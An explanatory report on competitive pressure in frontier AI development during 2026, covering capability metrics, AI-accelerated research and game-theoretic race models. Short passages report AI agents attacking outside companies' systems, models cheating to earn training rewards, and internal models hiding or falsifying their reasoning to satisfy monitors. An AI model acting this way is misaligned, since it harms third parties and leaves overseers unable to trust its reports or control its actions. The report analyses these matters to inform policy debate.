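# Will competition keep frontier AI development from slowing, and what would change that?

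## The companies, the countries and what "slower" means

Frontier AI means the most capable artificial intelligence systems at a given time, released or not. A handful of companies can build them, most of them American and the rest Chinese. The companies compete for customers, investors and staff, while their governments compete for national power. During 2026 the heads of the leading American companies began to say that these systems were becoming more capable too quickly for safety work to keep up. Few of them thought that one company could safely slow down alone. Executives, officials and researchers now disagree about whether competing companies are likely to slow down, and which events or rules would make them.

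Their answers in December 2026 differ widely. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has ruled out a pause because he thinks China would not join it and might pull ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), also rejects a pause, calling it "infeasible and undesirable", but he wants companies to slow down enough to get through the present period safely. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Eli Lifland (2026) says he would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China. He would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as the race with China allowed.

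Some observers doubt that the companies mean what they say. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. On September 9, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), listed the Massachusetts audits among the measures the company supports and endorsed four California bills, some of which it had earlier declined to back. Motives are hard to separate in any case. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, M.G. Siegler (2026) noted that a company might also slow down to shut out newcomers, to control its spending, or because it had run out of computing capacity. In September, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was discussing a joint voluntary pause with his staff, the company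 stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan to save computing capacity, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

### July to December 2026

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had attacked the systems of outside companies. By July 30 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to back an international framework that could slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its frontier training. On September 3 it released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, with large gains in science, coding and cybersecurity. On September 12 Amodei published an essay calling for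 slower gains in capability, and within a day the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) had agreed with him. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence later advocated some of the same steps. Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market on November 19. By November 23 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Altman and OpenAI's Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable AI should become relative to people.

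### The competitors and what they stand to lose

A developer or country faces competitive pressure when it expects to lose customers, investment, staff or national power if it slows and its rivals do not. This pressure affects competitors in different ways.

Anthropic makes the Claude models. Its share sale was the largest in history and valued the company at $1.5 trillion on its debut (Combs, 2026, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was preparing a listing on a similar scale when Altman said in September that safety concerns would delay it. SpaceXAI, the AI division of Musk's SpaceX, makes the Grok models. All three businesses have lost more money than they have made, because AI costs so much to build, according to Arab News' *Anthropic surges in market debut after biggest IPO on record* (2026). They therefore depend on investors who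 expect future models to earn back the cost of present ones, and a company whose models stopped improving while its rivals' got better would find it harder to persuade them.

Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, can pay for AI out of large advertising businesses, so they risk their position more than their survival. By Siegler's account, Google had returned to the front but slipped again by August. Meta has had less of a lead to protect and would gain ground if only the leaders slowed. A rule that slowed everyone equally would leave its relative position unchanged. Microsoft and Amazon show that a large technology company can accept being a follower. Their chief executives have said they are comfortable letting others lead, which is easier for them to say because both companies own large stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI.

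The best-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which publish many of their models as open weights that anyone can download and run. Amodei wrote, in a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Chinese companies would give up the chance to close that gap if they slowed down. If American companies slowed down, the US government would risk losing that lead and would also face an economic cost. Axios reported in July that roughly 40% of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI. Connor Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, cited a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of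 US gross domestic product in 2027.

How investors would treat a company that slowed is less clear than these figures suggest. AI stocks fell in the days after the September calls for restraint. But *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the morning Amodei announced the six-week training delay. This is thin evidence, since it covers only one morning's trading and the delay was short.

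### From research to release

A new model begins with research, in which staff run many smaller experiments to find better designs, data and training methods. Pretraining follows, and is the first and largest stage of building the model itself. The model learns from very large amounts of text and other data, mostly by predicting what comes next. This produces the model's weights, the numbers that hold everything it has learned. Anyone who steals a copy of the weights has the model, which is why Amodei gave better protection of the weights as one purpose of Anthropic's delay.

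Later training turns the pretrained model into a useful one. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it passes a test. This stage has driven much of the recent gain in capability. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes a known weakness of this stage, which is that as models become more capable, they get better at earning the reward by cheating.

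The developer's staff then start to use the model, for ordinary work and for research on its successors. Release to customers usually follows. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the company's safeguards in much the same way, into those for research, internal deployment and external deployment. With Astra, OpenAI added a compulsory alignment test before wider internal use. Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its developers intend. In practice the stages overlap. Research on the next model continues while the current one is still in training, and internal use feeds back into research.

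### Four meanings of "slower"

Because there are several stages, people who talk about slowing AI can mean quite different things.

| What slows | Example from 2026 | What can continue meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | Anthropic paused launches of new frontier models | Research, training and internal use |
| Internal use | Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help to improve later ones | Training, and research with older models |
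| Training | OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run; Anthropic postponed a pretraining run | Research and smaller training runs |
| Capability gain | Amodei and others called for it in September | Releases of products built on existing models |

A company can decide on any of the changes in the first three rows and announce it, and an inspector with enough access could check that it happened. A lower rate of capability gain is a result that may or may not follow from those decisions. In the rest of the discussion, "pace" means this rate, the rise in the capability of the best systems per month or year, and "pacing" means lowering it on purpose without stopping development. Amodei describes the same aim in the first of his two essays, where he wrote that pacing does not mean halting training and that progress would "still seem fast".

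In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than the ones they sold and were struggling to make them safe enough to release, according to Mills, who cited more than two dozen sources. Meanwhile, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Anyone judging the frontier by what customers could buy would have missed that advance. Some employees wanted to keep the strongest models for internal use permanently. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

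Delaying training can also leave the pace of AI development almost unchanged. Lifland estimated that Anthropic's six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's research continued, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", but he was comparing them with the few months that separate American rivals. A postponement can therefore weaken a company's competitive position considerably while barely slowing progress at the frontier.

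### Recursive self-improvement

The strongest reason for treating pace as a safety matter is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors, which then help to build the next ones. Amodei describes it as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as writing code that filters training data. At the other end, each model would build its successor with no human taking part in the process or understanding it.

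Nobody reports having achieved fully autonomous self-improvement. Lehane wrote in September that it "is not happening today", although OpenAI's agents could do some research tasks that would take a skilled person several days. He declined to call this recursive self-improvement. Three days later Amodei used the term for what was already happening across the industry, and said it had made AI advance drastically faster since about the summer. The two statements conflict less than they appear to, because Lehane reserved the term for full automation while Amodei also applied it to partial automation. Both men describe AI as speeding up AI research. By June, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code.

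People need weeks or months to test a model, find out why it misbehaves and fix it. If each model shortens the wait for the next, they will have less and less time for this work, while the models become harder to check. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy human monitors. Pachocki wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

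Self-improvement also gives companies more to lose from a pause of a given length, because when better models speed up research, a company that is ahead may pull further ahead. Companies could therefore become more afraid of falling behind just as the case for slowing becomes stronger.

Estimates differ on how much slowing would be enough. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Now that researchers have more capable models to study, he believes even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Much of the disagreement about China therefore comes from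 different technical judgements about how hard alignment is.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Participants on all sides describe their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, after a puzzle in which the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess, even though they would both do better if both stayed silent.

If two competing AI companies both slow down, each keeps its position and both face less danger. If only one slows, it loses customers and investors, and the danger remains because its rival builds the system anyway. If neither slows, they stay level and run the full risk. A company that reasons only about its own advantage will therefore press on whatever its rival does, because it gains ground on a cautious rival and avoids losing ground to a fast one. When both companies reason this way, both end up worse off than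 if both had slowed. A proposal summarised by Fudan University calls for leading laboratories in several countries to pause together, with checks on whether they have, because a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without achieving its safety aims.

The argument holds only if each company would rather keep going when its rival slows down. A company that feared disaster enough might prefer both companies slowing down to winning the race, because a catastrophe caused by its own system would harm it too. It would then slow down if it could trust its rival to do the same, and the obstacle would be not knowing what the rival was doing in private. This is why several proposals focus on inspection. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of one-off decisions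 to slow down. The first step in Amodei's plan, which Anthropic has begun to carry out alone, is to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with roughly an employee's access.

Amodei also thinks competition can push companies towards safer practices. In what he calls a race to the top, a company adopts a safer practice, recruits choose that company because of it, and rivals copy the practice to avoid losing talent. He concedes that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, treats that concession as the main objection. He argues that Anthropic, by racing to stay in front, induces others to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate for superintelligence.

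## How fast the frontier has moved and what feeds it

Judging whether AI companies have slowed down requires a measure of capability that works across companies and over several years. A single benchmark, or standard set of questions or tasks, rarely lasts that long, because the best models soon get almost everything in it right. Epoch AI, a research group, therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. According to its *Epoch impact report 2025*, each model needs scores on at least four benchmarks from a pool of more than three dozen. Epoch then estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

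The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. Globaia, a site that charts the index, points out that only the difference between two scores is meaningful. Old scores also shift slightly whenever Epoch refits the index with new data. For example, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in an earlier dataset and 153.1 in September 2026.

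Using data from September 1, 2026, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the thirteen reasoning models that took the top score when they came out. Developers train these models to work through a problem in writing before answering. The line rises by 14 points a year, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A second line, fitted to ten models without reasoning, rises by 6 points a year, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. On this measure, the pace more than doubled at about the time companies adopted a new training method. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, estimated a 90% acceleration and dated it to April 2024, so the turning point is uncertain by about half a year.

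The newest scores are above Epoch's trend line. Epoch's newsletter of November 11, *The Epoch Brief*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, up from an earlier high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. Extended to that week, the line is at about 168, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174 for the next record-setting model. Fable 5.2 is therefore at the top of the range and six points above the line, or about five months of progress at the trend rate. One score that high could be luck, but GPT-6 Astra was also almost four points above the line in September, and about a week after Fable 5.2 appeared, Epoch found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The pace probably did pick up in the autumn, though three scores are too few to say by how much.

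A new model's apparent gain also depends on which tests the index includes. On the ECI, GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by about eight points, or more than half a year of progress. But the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored both models at 61 on its own Intelligence Index (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It records how long people take over a set of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. A model with a five-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person five hours, however long the model itself needs.

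Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives values from METR's data file as it stood on October 6, 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. At an 80% chance of success, their horizons were only 49 and 70 minutes. The newer model thus looks 2.4 times as capable if the user accepts a 50% chance of success, but only 1.4 times as capable if the user needs more reliability.

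The longer figures are also very imprecise. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. Its original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so a strong model fails too few of them to show where its limit lies. METR has since added tasks, but it has trouble keeping up with new models. It warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity may delay measurements or cause it to skip some models. When Metavert read the file in October, METR had last logged an update on May 8, before Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra came out.

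The older measurements support Epoch's finding that progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses the logarithm of the time horizon, which turns steady doubling into a straight line. Epoch's earlier analysis found a 40% acceleration in time horizons in October 2024, smaller and later than the acceleration in the ECI. METR's public series had no data for the second half of 2026, when the calls for restraint came.

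### Perplexity

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published a series of measurements that companies normally keep private. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from learning to predict during pretraining. He therefore wants developers to track how well their models predict. He acknowledged that the measurements would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood.

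Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. A pretrained model reads "I really like" and assigns a probability to each token that might follow, a token being a word or part of a word. If the sentence goes on with "chocolate", the tester looks up the probability the model gave that word. The tester does the same for every token in the text, takes the natural logarithm of each probability, averages the results and reverses the sign:

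L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

N is the number of tokens and L is the log-perplexity, also called the loss. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. The text has to be new to the model, since otherwise the model could score well by recalling it. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The last column converts them into the average (geometric mean) probability of the correct token.

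| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |

Pachocki expects further new abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. The step from 40% to 47% looks small compared with the gain in ability that came with it. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a Chinese article on the post, OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when, at about 0.76, they suddenly began to produce one solution after another. Equal improvements in prediction may therefore lead to unequal gains in ability.

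Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's series for METR. The series covers 13 models, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's codebase. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

A pretrained model's perplexity does not measure gains from later training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period, OpenAI's ECI score rose from 126 to 153 because of later training, above all reinforcement learning. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability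 scores of 127 and 149.

The sudden fall in 2026 may be an artefact of measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is one. Mowshowitz doubts it but accepts that it is possible, since OpenAI admits that the test text was small. The chart also may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That change cannot by itself explain a break in 2026, because it came two years earlier.

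A more serious challenge is that the fall is real but does not mark a new rate of progress. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described the model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as the result of two years of research. On gw's account, once OpenAI had fixed its problems, it could apply those results together and use computing power it had already accumulated, so the steep line will flatten when the backlog runs out. OpenAI's chart cannot settle the matter because it leaves out how much computing power each model took, which Raschka would like to see.

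Anthropic followed on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which shows the company's own loss curve also falling over time. But loss levels are hard to compare across companies because each uses its own tokenizer and data.

### Release frequency

Epoch's September dataset also gives release dates. The table below counts the dates on which each developer released at least one model that Epoch has scored, so several sizes of a model launched together count once. Epoch does not score every model, so the true numbers are higher.

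| Developer | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to August 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Google | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Meta | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| xAI | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 5 | 3 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together launched 18 models in 2024 and 28 in 2025, and are launching them at a rate of about 31 a year in 2026. But the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose at a constant rate for most of that time. Only 11 of the companies' 47 launches since January 2025 set a new record on the index. The others were mostly cheaper, smaller or specialised models, or models that caught up with a rival's.

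Google was busier still that autumn, releasing four models in seven weeks and ending with Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Gemini 4 Carbon, released to selected users on October 28, scored nine points above its predecessor and took first place on the firm's index. Neon ranked only third, but it also benefited customers by matching the coding performance of leading Claude models at about half the cost per task.

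Counting releases can also mislead in the other direction, because the ECI dates a model by its public launch. While a company keeps a stronger model internal, its public scores stay flat, and the eventual release looks like a sudden jump. OpenAI's perplexity chart includes an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's public scores for the coming months could suggest a slowdown only because it has paused launches.

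### AI's effect on AI research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) is the most detailed published account of how the company's staff use AI in research. It reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had worked fewer total hours than people. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, although the company's computing power had also grown a good deal.

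Success rates are more informative than inputs such as hours worked and money spent. On November 18 OpenAI published a sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to Huxiu's report on it, in October agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*).

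Doubling the success rate on such tasks does not double the speed of research. If agents did half the work on a project instantly and the other half took as long as before, the project would take half as long, and further improvement in the agents' half would not shorten it. OpenAI likewise says of its own data that, as automation spreads, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' time and limit the pace of research. In the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI still concluded that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress", though it expected overall progress to lag behind the figures for agent use.

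According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), however, Google DeepMind reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute, and Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. When Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

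The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account in an interview, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 29, 2026). Both statements could be true if the effect became large only with the later Gemini 4 models. But the measurements behind the October finding deserve more weight for the months they cover, because Kavukcuoglu was giving his own judgement and had a fast run of releases to explain.

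Anthropic's results look more like an acceleration. According to Huxiu, METR estimated in November that the capability of the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's researchers thought AI-assisted research was probably an important cause, but they could not rule out others. Anthropic's public scores also rose faster, with its best score in Epoch's table increasing by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025 and by about 22 points a year from then until June 2026.

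*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous LessWrong thread opened in 2024, offers an alternative explanation based on breaking down the ECI by company. Progress sped up at OpenAI in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and by a similar factor at Anthropic in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speedup to coding agents, which were still too weak. Anthropic may have made large-scale reinforcement learning work a year after OpenAI did. If so, each company has had one burst of faster progress, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice.

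The shape of Anthropic's curve is also disputed. METR's graph appears to include unreleased models and has a recent trend of 29 points a year. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph in several ways and found that the data also fit a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. Growth would still have sped up in that case, but there would be a smaller change to attribute to AI-assisted research.

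If AI agents produce a general speed-up, it should eventually appear at every company that uses them heavily. By October, a speed-up had appeared at Anthropic and in OpenAI's pretraining, though each had another plausible explanation. Google had looked for one and found little. The evidence suggests that research work has sped up somewhat, but not how much of the rise in capability this has caused.

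### Data, chips, power and money

Companies make better models by using more computing power, better data or more efficient methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure the effects of the last two separately. They took the published training recipe and the public text collection of each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over that period, better data made pretraining 12.0 times as efficient, and better training recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs were far smaller than frontier training runs, so the proportions may differ at the frontier. Still, such gains let a company improve its models without buying more chips.

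Rivalry pushes companies to spend on all of this at once. A company that expects its competitors to build larger data centres has reason to order chips early and to outbid them for researchers. The rising ECI can't be used to measure that pressure, because there is no comparison case with the same science since 2023 but only one developer.

The spread of reasoning models shows how hard it is to isolate competition's effect on the pace of progress. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. Google and DeepSeek had their own by January 2025 and Anthropic by February, so competition helped spread the method within about five months. It is unknown whether competition also led to the method being developed sooner. Competition may even waste some effort, since companies that keep results secret repeat one another's experiments and divide the available chips among similar projects.

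Physical supply limits all of them. In its latest outlook, the International Energy Agency expects the world's data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026). They used about 485 in 2025 (Enlit World, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, 2026). That is growth of about 16% a year, with three quarters of the increase coming from AI facilities.

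The agency names delayed grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as the main constraints. Packaging joins processors and memory into one working unit, so a shortage of it delays finished chips even when factories have made enough processors. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, planned projects far exceed what the grids can support, and the agency expects some will never be built. The constraints also differ by country. Epoch estimated in November that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

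Funding is a different kind of limit because it depends on investors' expectations. If investors lost confidence, all the loss-making developers could slow down at once without any agreement among them, whereas a chip shortage mainly raises the price that rivals are willing to pay.

Companies also seldom leave scarce chips idle when they restrict one use of them. On August 7, OpenAI moved work on its Astra model into more secure research environments after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers shifted computing power to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

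## Race models in which rivalry cuts safety

Real companies divide limited staff and computing power between making AI models more capable and making them safer, a choice of degree that the two-option prisoner's dilemma leaves out. Several researchers have built mathematical models of how rivalry changes that division. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing only its own. The resulting probabilities of disaster depend on numbers the researchers chose, so they are not forecasts. These mathematical models are more useful for finding which assumptions make racing rational.

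### Enmity and the size of the lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

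A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards its rivals. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins. At e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. The follower can stay behind or cut its own safety far enough to overtake. If it stays behind, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s, so the follower can expect s(1 − e). To overtake, it has to be less safe than the leader by at least d. Its own AI would then succeed with a probability of at most s − d, which is also its expected payoff. The follower therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as

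s(1 − e) ≥ s − d, or more simply, s ≤ d/e.

The leader would lose everything in a disaster, so it chooses the highest level of safety it can without losing the race, s = min(1, d/e).

With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader can take every precaution. When the lead is close to zero, the leader takes almost no precautions unless enmity is also very low. By this reasoning, the leading American companies have little room for safety because only a few months separate them.

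Armstrong and colleagues suggested lowering enmity through shared technology, joint projects and agreement on common aims. Ownership stakes, such as Microsoft's in OpenAI and Amazon's in Anthropic, can have a similar effect.

The model can also show how risk changes with the number of teams and with what they know. It draws each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that differences in skill matter more than anything a team can gain by cutting corners. With µ = 2 and full enmity, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

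| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more risk. An exception is when teams know only their own capability and µ is high enough, because then only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

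Surprisingly, openness about progress can make a race less safe, because teams that learn they are nearly level have a strong reason to cut safety. If this is right, disclosures like OpenAI's perplexity chart carry a risk.

That warning depends on two strong assumptions: the team with the best score always wins, however small its lead, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) relaxes both. When luck also affects who wins, a team gains less by cutting safety. Rivals who learn they are far apart then compete less, which can outweigh the danger from rivals who learn they are close. Full information is more dangerous than private information only when a small lead nearly decides the race. If losing teams' AI can also cause a disaster, the risk rises, because weaker teams cut safety more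 and each team relies on the others' precautions.

A follower's behaviour also depends on how hostile the rivals are and how capable it is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models competing states and finds that a follower that is either moderately hostile or not very capable does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

### What a month of delay is worth

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asked how much of the incentive to race comes from the hope of winning. Gan modeled three laboratories during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory puts a fixed share of its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety, and uses the rest to serve customers. If all three put 50% into capability research, the period lasts 18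 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan took that duration and risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

Delay gives safety research more time, and a year of that research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%. But delay also lengthens the time people live with dangerous systems. Gan measures the net benefit of one more month, called the value of a month, as the fall in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 corresponds to the 75% chance of catastrophe. When the laboratories put 50% into research, another month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083, which Gan writes as 8.3% a month.

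A laboratory accepts the delay only if this value exceeds a hurdle, which has three parts:

- Discounting. Income that arrives later is worth less, by r = 0.25% a month. A common rule binding all the laboratories would have to clear only this part.
- The hazard externality. A catastrophe would destroy all three businesses, but each laboratory counts only the loss of its own. Delay must therefore reduce the hazard three times as much before it seems worthwhile, which adds 0.50% a month.
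- The contest. A head start improves a laboratory's chance of winning the main commercial prize, which adds 7.5% a month.

For n laboratories, the hurdle is

nr + κ(n − 1)π.

Here π, the prize's share of the industry's final value, is set by Gan at one half. The contest's sensitivity, κ, is 0.075, so a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a given rival by 2.5. The total is about 8.3% a month, or 33 times the hurdle for a common rule. The table shows the results when Gan removes the contest or the externality.

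| Case | Research share | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, with both forces | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. Removing it after the externality closes only 39%, because the two forces multiply each other, and the average of the two figures is 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, and the externality matters slightly more than the contest.

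Gan got the 7.5% by assuming that racing laboratories would put 50% of their computing power into research and then setting the contest's strength to whatever would make them do so. It does not measure how strongly companies want to win. The result therefore shows that discounting and the externality cannot explain such fast racing if the laboratories believe the danger is that high.

The laboratories may believe the chance of catastrophe is much lower. When it is below about 11.8%, discounting and the externality are enough to push them past 50% without any prize. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median estimates of 5 to 10%. Those estimates are not for a full-speed takeoff, so the comparable figure should be higher. Still, persuading executives that the danger is large might slow them as much as weakening the contest would.

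The model also assumes that time makes AI safer. If laboratories learned nothing from safety research during a delay, the value of a month would be negative, and even a common rule would not slow development. For simplicity, the model has each laboratory choose one research share for the entire period. When firms can change speed at any date, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), restraint can also be an equilibrium.

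### The White House Accord in Gan's model

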